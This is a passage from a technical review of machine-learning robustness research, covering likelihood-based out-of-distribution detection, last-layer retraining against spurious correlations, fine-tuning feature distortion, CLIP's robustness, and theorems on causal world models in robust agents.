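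None of these comparisons establishes whether the network causally uses hair colour or gender. To establish that, researchers would have to find both features in the network's activations, change one at a time, and see which change widens the gap between the two denoising errors. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) come somewhat closer in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*. They map where in the picture the denoising errors arise and which regions the network attends to, and use these maps to study the classifiers' biases, including their dependence on the background. They conclude that diffusion classifiers are also biased, but in different ways from discriminative vision-language models.

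### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that p(x) can fail badly as a safety check. Researchers had long proposed that a system should decline to answer when p(x) is too low, since a generative model that had learned what its data are like would be expected to recognise pictures of something else. The team trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image.

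| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.057 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

Each colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension means the model assigns a typical image of a house number about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical image of an animal or vehicle. Outliers did not cause the gap, and other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to animals and vehicles.

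Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap, for a restricted form of Glow, to the smaller variance of the house-number images and to the curvature of the model's density. A related explanation starts from the fact that the average number of bits a model needs has two parts. *Resultant* (2024) describes an analysis that separates them:

average bits = entropy of the new data + mismatch between the new data and the model

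Entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe an image with a perfect model of the image set. House numbers are simple pictures, with smooth backgrounds and little detail. A model trained on them needs 2.057 bits per dimension to describe them, and the model trained on animals needs only 0.332 more. This mismatch is smaller than the difference in complexity between the two sets. That fits the observation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) that the failure arises particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data.

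A model trained on animals never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them a higher probability density, because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions and unit variance, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it because there is much more volume at that distance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the model's data, so that an unusually high value also counts as suspicious. Their test caught several of the difficult cases.

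Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) developed this into a geometric account in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. For example, a model in three dimensions might put 99.9% of its probability on a flat disc and 0.1% on a thin needle far away. If the disc and needle are 10,000 times as long as they are thick, the density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that at the centre of the disc, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. Simple images are like the needle because they vary in fewer directions. Kamkari and colleagues estimated the number of such directions around an image and treated the image as familiar only if both that number and the likelihood were high. This method matched or beat the best methods built on the same kinds of model.

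Geometry explains how a model can assign high density to images it rarely generates, but not why it puts high density near images of house numbers. For models like Glow, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that the architecture mainly captures fine local detail and relationships between neighbouring pixels. These patterns are common to many kinds of photograph. If they dominate the likelihood, a model can predict pixels very well while its score reflects little of what the picture shows.

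Li, Kumar and Pathak's classifiers compare the likelihood of one image under different labels, so whatever makes that image simple largely cancels out, and the failure does not undermine their results. But it does mean we can't assume that a model trained on p(x) will detect inputs unlike its training data. A generative classifier trained on animals and vehicles, when shown a house number, still picks whichever animal or vehicle fits best, and the raw likelihood may not reveal that the image is unfamiliar.

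Discriminative classifiers are no better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their representations lay from those of the training images. The AUC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and it represented the two in much the same way.

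Likelihood is more useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs when it is computed on a good representation instead of on pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that a diffusion model trained on the animal and vehicle photographs also assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers. They then trained a second diffusion model on the representations of a network trained only to label those photographs, and its likelihoods separated the two sets much better.

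In a larger test, they compared two encoders with the same architecture, both trained without labels on the same images. MAE had learned to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, and DINO had learned to give similar representations to different views of the same image. Likelihoods computed on DINO's representations detected unfamiliar images with an average AUC of 0.872, against 0.638 for MAE's. The training objective did affect what the representations were useful for, but reconstruction was the worse of the two objectives for detecting unfamiliar images.

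## Image classifiers that encode the right feature but rely on the wrong one

When a classifier labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, the layers that compute the representation may have lost the information about the bird, or they may have kept it while the final layer gives it too little weight. The final layer of an ordinary classifier is easy to separate from the rest, because it is a linear formula that turns the representation into a score for each label. If researchers refit that formula and change nothing else, any improvement must come from information that was already in the representation.

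### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this idea both as a diagnosis and as a repair. *Last-layer retraining* works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way on data that contain a shortcut.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set with equal numbers of every combination of label and shortcut, so that waterbirds appear over land as often as over water.
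4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the frozen representation of these examples.
5. Compare the worst-group accuracy of the old and new final layers.

The method trains a linear probe for the label, then makes the probe part of the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues drew ten random balanced subsets from the validation data, fitted the regression on each and averaged the weights. They tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model must classify whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the shortcut is words such as "never". The comparison method, group DRO, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group, and requires a group label for every training example.

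| Accuracy (%) | Worst group, before | Worst group, refitted | Worst group, group DRO | Average, before | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Refitting one layer roughly matched group DRO on three of the four benchmarks. It lowered average accuracy by up to 4.9 points, because the background does help predict the bird in data like the training data. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, which is why they start so far above the 32.2% of the network that Li, Kumar and Pathak trained from scratch. Their generative classifier reached 79.4% without a balanced set.

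The original final layer did use the bird to some extent. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on ordinary images and on images of birds against plain grey.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
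| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

On images without backgrounds, all three networks classified the birds about equally well using their original final layers. The score for a picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. So the networks causally use the bird, as the classifier in the cow example uses shape, but a misleading background can outweigh it.

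Blanking out the shortcut is not always a fair test. Another dataset, Dominoes, stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. Painting the digit black doesn't remove its influence, because a black square looks more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. Refitting avoids this problem. It recovered the clothing with high accuracy, but not cars and trucks when the digit always matched the label. When the digit matched 99% or 95% of the time, the refitted layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on cars and trucks too.

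The last layer accounts for only part of the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained just the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on images whose textures had been scrambled by style transfer, and the classifier's shape bias rose from 21% to 34%. Training the entire network on such images gives 81%.

### What pretraining had already supplied

If refitting the final layer reveals how good a representation is, researchers can use it to compare training methods. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) did this for group DRO and other robust training methods in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 90.6% in the worst group and ordinary training scored 68.8%. After refitting, group DRO scored 90% and ordinary training scored 91.1%. No robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training on any dataset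 they tried. The robust methods had mostly improved the final layer, while the features stayed much the same.

Architecture and pretraining mattered more. Across dozens of networks, those with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, whether they were convolutional networks or vision transformers. ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network, had the highest worst-group accuracy, with 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Chest X-rays were an exception to this pattern. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the drain that doctors insert to treat one. Refitting often brought little improvement, which suggests that the original final layer already weighted the features sensibly.

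As a baseline, Izmailov and colleagues also refitted networks that had never trained on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights reached 88.2% without this training and 92.9% with it. One version of ConvNeXt improved only from 94% to 94.3%. Its pretraining data includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so the network could already recognise the birds. High decodability on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that training on data with a shortcut teaches the core feature. The other datasets give better evidence, because training on them improved every tested network's accuracy after refitting.

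The last layer of a pretrained network may also be the wrong one to take features from. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) fitted linear probes throughout pretrained vision transformers and found that when the new data differ from the pretraining data, probes on intermediate layers do better than probes on the final layers. So even if refitting the last layer fails, an earlier layer may still contain the feature.

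### Where the balanced examples come from

Balancing the training data against a shortcut requires knowing what the shortcut is. Even then, there may be few examples to use, particularly when data are scarce and the correlation is strong, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so a subset with equal numbers from all four groups could hold at most 4 × 56 = 224.

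This requirement seemed avoidable for a time, because LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that refitting helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that training squeezes the representations of each class together around its majority group, and that fresh examples undo this. But they measured hardly any squeezing in training runs of normal length.

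They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the refit. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On all four benchmarks, refitting with the standard proportions and no rebalancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within a standard deviation of ordinary training. Part of the apparent gain from refitting came from comparing it with a weakened baseline, because one common way of balancing the classes destabilises ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the examples used for refitting came from a validation set that was already better balanced than the training set.

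Another method that seems to need no group labels, automatic feature reweighting, balances the groups indirectly. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. For example, if γ is 4 and p is 0.95 for birds on their usual background and 0.10 for birds on other backgrounds, each bird on another background counts about 30 times as much as each bird on its usual one. If the birds on other backgrounds make up 5% of the data, they receive about 61% of the weight. This works if the network's mistakes coincide with the minority group. It still requires some examples that contradict the shortcut, because a shortcut that never fails in the available data produces no such mistakes.

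The 2025 results revise the account of why the variants that need fewer resources work, but they support the original diagnosis. In the controlled experiments, refitting the final layer at a given group ratio reached nearly the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio, most closely on CivilComments. The unbalanced training had therefore still produced usable features. Researchers have since applied the same test to other failures. For example, *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) refits the final layer on 200 balanced examples in models that many devices trained jointly on dissimilar data.

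### When the core feature is noisy

In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label and the background is wrong 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, asked what happens when the core feature is the noisier of the two. Their model extends the earlier example of X₁, Y and X₂, with noise of variance c² between the core feature and the label, and of variance s² between the label and the spurious feature. The best predictor on the training data gives the core feature a share of

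α = s² / (c² + s²)

and the spurious feature the remaining 1 − α. Suppose the network stores this mixture as a single feature. At test time the correlation is gone and the spurious part is pure noise, but the refit can only rescale the mixture. Dividing by α restores the core part to full strength and gives the noise a weight of (1 − α)/α, which equals c²/s². The squared error is then 1 + c²/s² times the lowest possible. If c² is 1 and s² is 10, that is 1.1 times. With the values swapped it is 11 times, and scaling up by less leaves the core signal too weak.

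Ye and colleagues study two-layer linear networks with unlimited data. They prove that the error after long training is at most this multiple of the optimum when the core feature is the less noisy one. When the core feature is noisier, they prove a lower bound on the error, and the error can again exceed the optimum by a factor of the order of c²/s².

To test this on images, they flipped some of the labels, trained pretrained networks on the altered data, and compared the refitted accuracy with that of the pretrained networks without this training. On Waterbirds, training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when no labels were flipped. Training lowered accuracy when 6% of labels were flipped, just above the 5% noise in the background, and lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were flipped. On a version of Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

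The proposed remedy freezes part of the pretrained representation, chosen without using the labels, and trains the rest. At 10% label noise, it reached 92.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 87.6% for ordinary training. Using only frozen features gave 93.1%, so at that noise level the benefit came from preserving the pretrained features. Just Train Twice scored 78.6%. The examples it repeats in training include mislabelled ones, which is a risk for any method that uses errors as a substitute for group labels.

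### How fine-tuning distorts features

Training can damage good features even when every label is correct. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task: linear probing, which fits only a new final layer, and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Averaged over ten datasets, fine-tuning was more accurate in distribution (85% against 83%) but less accurate out of distribution (59% against 66%).

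Their explanation uses a linear network that computes the features Bx and the output v · Bx. Gradient updates change B only along directions that occur in the training inputs, but the final layer v applies to every input. In one example, inputs have two coordinates and the true output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the final layer only needs to multiply it by 2. In the new training data, x₂ is always zero.

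Linear probing finds the multiplier 2 and is right for every input. Fine-tuning that starts from a multiplier of 1 adjusts both the multiplier and the feature's weight on x₁, and with very small steps both end at √2. Their product is 2, so the network fits the training data perfectly. But the feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1, so the network outputs 2x₁ + 1.41x₂. If the multiplier starts at 0, the coefficient on x₂ ends at 1.25, which is worse. If it starts at 2, the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

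That last case suggests fitting the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Kumar and colleagues found that, compared with full fine-tuning from the start, this raised OOD accuracy by 10 points and in-distribution accuracy by 1 point, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less. The advantage of linear probing depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With an older, weaker pretraining method, or with test images very close to the training images, fine-tuning could do better both in and out of distribution.

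*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that the two-step remedy can fail when the task requires features that pretraining did not supply. The first step then gives the existing features the wrong weights, even with unlimited data, because those weights also compensate for the missing features. In the paper's experiments, the second step distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning, enough to worsen test performance. The paper instead studies smaller learning rates for the inner layers. Linear probing alone does not distort the features, but it cannot learn new ones. Fine-tuning can also change the features a researcher wants to measure, which is part of the dispute over transformers trained on planetary orbits.

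### Features unrelated to the label

A network can fail under distribution shift even when its training data contains no shortcut. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Contamination* for two-layer networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. In their setting, the core features predict the label perfectly and the background features are independent of the label.

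A neuron that has come to respond to cows but not camels can also learn grass, even when grass is equally common with both animals and so carries no information about the label. Each cow picture that still contributes to the loss pushes the neuron's weights towards everything in the picture, including grass. Camel pictures would push the weights away from grass by the same amount, but the neuron is inactive on them and receives no gradient, so grass accumulates in the weights. If the background later changes in a way that lowers the neuron's input, its response to the cow weakens, and it disappears if the input falls below zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise in a linear network, where the two pushes cancel. The proof assumes a severe shift, in which the background features all change from positive to negative values.

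Their main experiment used CLIP, which stays unusually accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image. They took several CLIP image encoders as teachers. For each teacher, they trained a student network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's representations of ImageNet photographs. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations, again on ImageNet, and tested teachers and students on five image collections that differ from ImageNet, including sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions.

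| Architecture | ImageNet, teacher | ImageNet, student | OOD average, teacher | OOD average, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.2% | 76.3% | 51.5% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, has the largest OOD gap, 20.5 points, but its student was also 5.8 points worse on ImageNet, so some of that gap reflects imperfect copying. The ResNets give a cleaner comparison because their students were within 0.6 points of the teachers on ImageNet. Those students still fell 8 to 12 points behind under shift. This makes it harder to predict reliability from a representation, since two networks can have the same architecture, similar representations of familiar images and nearly the same accuracy on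 them, yet differ widely in accuracy on unfamiliar images.

It is less certain that feature contamination causes the gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in the copied representations should affect teacher and student alike, and they found signs of contamination in the students, such as neurons that distinguish the classes less sharply on shifted images. But a simpler explanation also fits. Many functions that match the teacher on photographs differ from it on sketches, so matching it on photographs does little to constrain what the student computes for a sketch. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

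Robust representations seem to retain information about the background. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Zhang and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to identify the style of each image. The error was 0.19% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 1.02% with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. CLIP's model was also better at recognising the objects in sketches, the style held out of training, with 85.7% accuracy compared with 76.5%. They conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps style and content in separate linear directions, which a final layer can weight independently.

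### Why CLIP is robust

Unlike ordinary classifiers, CLIP learned from 400 million images, from captions instead of class labels, and with a contrastive loss, which rewards a network for matching each image to its own caption among many others. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared models' effective robustness to find out which of these differences matters. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images alone, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy without moving a model off the usual line.

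To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr. They trained one network on the pictures with this text, as CLIP does, and another of the same design on the same pictures with class labels. Both fell roughly on the same line, so the captions had added no robustness. They then trained a network on 15 million varied web images, using class names found in the captions as ordinary labels. This network performed about as well as one trained in the style of CLIP, without a language model. They conclude that captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on diverse images that nobody has labelled.

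The caption-trained networks in the first comparison reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below CLIP, so the comparison could have missed a benefit of language that appears only in stronger models. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) repeated the comparison on more diverse data, training CLIP models and supervised classifiers on the same mixtures of clip art, paintings, sketches and other styles. Both became more robust as the mixture grew more diverse. CLIP kept a small but consistent advantage, which was clearest when the test combined familiar classes and familiar styles in new ways. Supervised classifiers sometimes equalled it on a style absent from training. The claim that data determine robustness almost exclusively is therefore a little too strong, but the choice between captions and labels has a much smaller effect than the range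 of images.

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training target can matter more than that comparison implies. They trained student models to copy CLIP's representations using only ImageNet photographs, which closed about half the gap in effective robustness between ordinary ImageNet models and CLIP. However, CLIP had learned those representations from 400 million varied images.

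## Proofs about what a system that generalises must represent

Experiments like those on CLIP compare particular networks under particular shifts, so they cannot establish whether every robust system has to represent how its data arise. Two papers approach the problem mathematically. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system performs well under a wide range of shifts, its choices contain a causal model of the process behind the data. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) starts with a system that represents familiar images correctly and works out which constraints would make it represent new combinations correctly too.

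### Regret, causal models and local shifts

Richens and Everitt point out that Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 only establishes that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. The theorem is often cited as proof of a stronger claim, that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system.

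A task has *chance variables*, which make up the environment, a *decision*, and a *utility* that scores the result. An agent is anything that makes the decision. An image classifier counts, with the label as its decision and the loss, with its sign reversed, as its utility. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing a decision from what it observes. *Regret* is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible policy:

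δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

The causal model is a *causal Bayesian network*. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. If X and Y are two diseases, an ordinary joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often they occur together. A causal model also predicts what happens to Y when someone sets X to a value x, an intervention written do(X = x).

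The shifts in the theorem are *local interventions*, which apply a fixed rule to a variable regardless of the values of any other variables. A local intervention might set the variable to a constant, move every object in a picture ten pixels to the left, or turn every yes into a no. A *mixture* applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Some shifts fall outside this class, including biased selection of examples and the appearance of new variables.

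Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal model of everything that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The proof assumes that the decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the utility, and that the best decision depends on how the chance variables are distributed. It also holds only for "almost all" environments; the exceptions are finely tuned, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of another variable but never the expected utility.

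### Reading a causal model from a doctor's choices

The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Richens and Everitt illustrate the setting with a doctor and two diseases, though the numbers used here are not theirs. Patients may have disease X, Y, both or neither, and nobody can observe the diseases directly. The doctor decides whether to give a painkiller, which gains 3 points if the patient has Y and loses 1 point otherwise. An observer knows these values but sees only the doctor's decisions.

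In one ward, a treatment has cured everyone of X. Let p be the unknown share of these patients who have Y. The painkiller's average value is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. The doctor gives it, which reveals only that p is at least 25%. The observer then mixes in patients who have been cured of both diseases, for whom the painkiller always costs 1 point. If a patient comes from the original ward with probability q, the average value is

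q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

A doctor with no regret gives the painkiller when this is positive and withholds it when it is negative. If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(4 × 0.625) = 0.4.

The observer repeats this in a ward where an intervention has given everyone X. If the switch now comes at q = 0.3125, then p = 0.8. Intervening on X raises the share of patients with Y from 40% to 80%, so X causes Y. Records of how often the diseases occur together could not have shown this, because they would fit equally well if Y caused X.

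The general proof works backwards from the utility, first finding the tables for its direct causes, then using those to find the tables for their causes, and so on. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent that controls an outcome despite disturbances must take into account how the outcome's causes influence it, and then how their own causes influence them.

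Now allow the doctor some regret. Near the switching point the two decisions are almost equally good, so the doctor may switch too early or too late. An observer who sees a switch at q can conclude only that

(1 − δ)/(4q) ≤ p ≤ (1 + δ)/(4q)

When δ is 0.1 points, p lies between 0.36 and 0.44 in the first ward and between 0.72 and 0.88 in the second. Doubling δ doubles the width of both ranges. When δ reaches a third of a point, the ranges meet and the observer can no longer tell whether X affects Y. If X had only a weak effect on Y, the ranges would meet at a much smaller δ, so weak causal links are the first to be lost from the recovered model as δ grows.

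Richens and Everitt tested the method in 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in utility between the two decisions, they still recovered the right causal graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent was a program, not a trained network. It computed the best decision and chose at random whenever the worse decision was also within the permitted regret.

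### Robustness implies the model, but not the reverse

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse. A complete causal model in which every probability is nearly right is enough to work out a nearly optimal policy under any of these shifts, though it helps only if the agent acts on it. A partly correct model, which a probe is more likely to find, carries no such guarantee. Suppose the doctor knows that 40% of patients in the first ward have Y and wrongly assumes the same of the second. The doctor makes the best decision every time in the first ward, but in the second withholds the painkiller whenever q is between 0.3125 and 0.625, losing up to 1 point per patient. Checking the doctor's figure for the first ward would not reveal this error.

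The theorem therefore implies that a system without the causal information cannot be robust to every shift in the class. This negative inference follows more directly than a positive one, but it is hard to apply, because a failed probe does not prove that information is absent and every real system is robust to some shifts and not others. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of shifts has learned a less complete causal model, but they do not prove how much of the model a given set requires.

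If the training data fit "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally well, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from the new domains can sometimes settle the direction, because intervening on a cause also changes the distribution of its effects. This gives a theoretical reason to compare several training environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for classifiers that associate cows with grass.

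One might object that the theorem's assumption already contains its conclusion, since an agent that responds correctly to every mixture of interventions has in effect answered many causal questions. Richens and Everitt find the result surprising because the answers all concern a single decision, yet they reveal relations between hidden variables. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it does not make the assumption easier to satisfy, since the doctor in the example still has to decide correctly for every value of q.

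A more serious difficulty is that the theorem starts from one policy for each shift and does not restrict how the agent found these policies. In Richens and Everitt's own version of the example, the doctor may adapt to each new population by trial and error. An observer can still reconstruct the causal model from the resulting decisions, but the doctor need not have known it beforehand. The claim that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model in advance applies only to agents that adapt without retraining. The proof assumes that these agents are told which shift has occurred. This assumption is harmless because it makes the task easier, and the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does.

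The theorem assumes that an agent's decisions don't change its environment, which would exclude most robots. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version without this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about new goals in a fixed environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals it contains.

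The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a robot presses a button that opens a door with probability 0.7. It is told either to raise its left arm first and then have the door open at most r times in ten presses, or to raise its right arm first and then have the door open more than r times. A perfect agent raises the arm that goes with the more likely result. The chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the agent switches to the left arm when r reaches 7. A switch at that point implies that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

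For an imperfect agent, let δ now be a failure rate, so that the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If this holds up to depth n, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P at 0.7 and n at 101, the bound on the error is 0.065 for an agent that never falls short, 0.092 for a failure rate of 50% and 0.20 for a failure rate of 90%. An agent that often fails must still have learned a good deal if its goals are long enough. The bound is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.001, even a perfect agent can have an error of 0.0045, which is more than four times P. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned that a one-in-a-thousand accident can happen.

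Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need to learn these probabilities. It has to pick the best action, but not estimate how likely that action is to work. The result on goals therefore has little bearing on ordinary classifiers, which make one decision per input, but the causal theorem does apply to them.

In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments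 the agent cannot fully observe.

The earlier theorem matters more for distribution shift. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. If two features always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know this once an intervention changes one of them separately.

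### Choices and activations

Both theorems recover a model from behaviour, so "has learned" means less than it may seem to. Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, since a network computes its choices from them, but this is true only in a weak sense. The observer needed the doctor's decisions at many values of q to find p, while the network's activations on any one input need to determine only one decision. The information may lie in the network's weights, spread over its responses to many inputs.

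The world model may also take an unexpected form. A doctor could carry a card with the entries "first ward: 0.625" and "second ward: 0.3125" and give the painkiller whenever q exceeds the number for that ward. This doctor has no regret and satisfies the theorem. The card does not list the 40% or state that X causes Y, although anyone who knows the utilities can work out both from it. The theorems therefore do not imply that a linear probe will find the causal variables, or that changing an internal value will alter the output as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues say that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

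Part of the confusion arises because researchers use "world model" in different senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mean a representation of the world's state, which must be simple to read out. Richens and colleagues mean the rules by which the state changes, and they allow any procedure for extracting them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that the term remains "surprisingly ambiguous" across the field.

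Extracting an agent's model from its behaviour works when the activations are inaccessible, and it does not require training a probe that may itself have learned the answer. But it can underestimate what the agent has learned. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, a probe could find knowledge that the agent's choices do not reveal.

Richens and colleagues also criticise attempts to prove that a network has a world model by intervening on its internal states. These attempts require the network to respond to a changed internal state as it would to a changed world, and Richens and colleagues think this comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. The criticism has force when researchers assume that the network will respond consistently to interventions they have not tried, but much less against experiments that measure the response and could show it to be inconsistent.

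### New combinations of familiar factors

The causal theorem does not establish when a correct representation of familiar data will remain correct on new data. Brady and colleagues study this question for one kind of shift, in which familiar things appear together for the first time. An example is a picture of a penguin in a desert, when the training pictures show penguins only in snow.

They assume that a function f produces each image x from a list of factors z, divided into K *slots*, one for each concept:

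x = f(z₁, z₂, …, z_K)

The training images cover only some combinations of slot values. The new combinations are all the others whose parts each occur somewhere in training. A representation is correct if it recovers every slot separately, although it may list the slots in a different order and encode the contents of each in its own way. *Compositional generalisation* means that a representation correct on the training combinations is also correct on all the new ones.

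A model can obtain such a representation in two ways. It can learn a *decoder*, which turns slots into images, and then invert it by finding the slots that reproduce a given image. Or it can learn an *encoder*, which goes directly from the image to the slots. Brady and colleagues call the first approach generative, but in a different sense from "generative classifier".

Neither approach can work if f is unrestricted, since two processes might produce identical images for every familiar combination but different images of a penguin in a desert. Brady and colleagues therefore assume that f is smooth and invertible, and that it is a sum of one function per slot plus a limited set of polynomial terms for interactions between slots. In the simplest case, which has no interactions, if a pixel has a brightness of 10 for a camel in snow, 9 for a penguin in snow and 6 for a camel in a desert, a decoder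 without interactions that fits these values must give 6 + 9 − 10 = 5 for a penguin in a desert.

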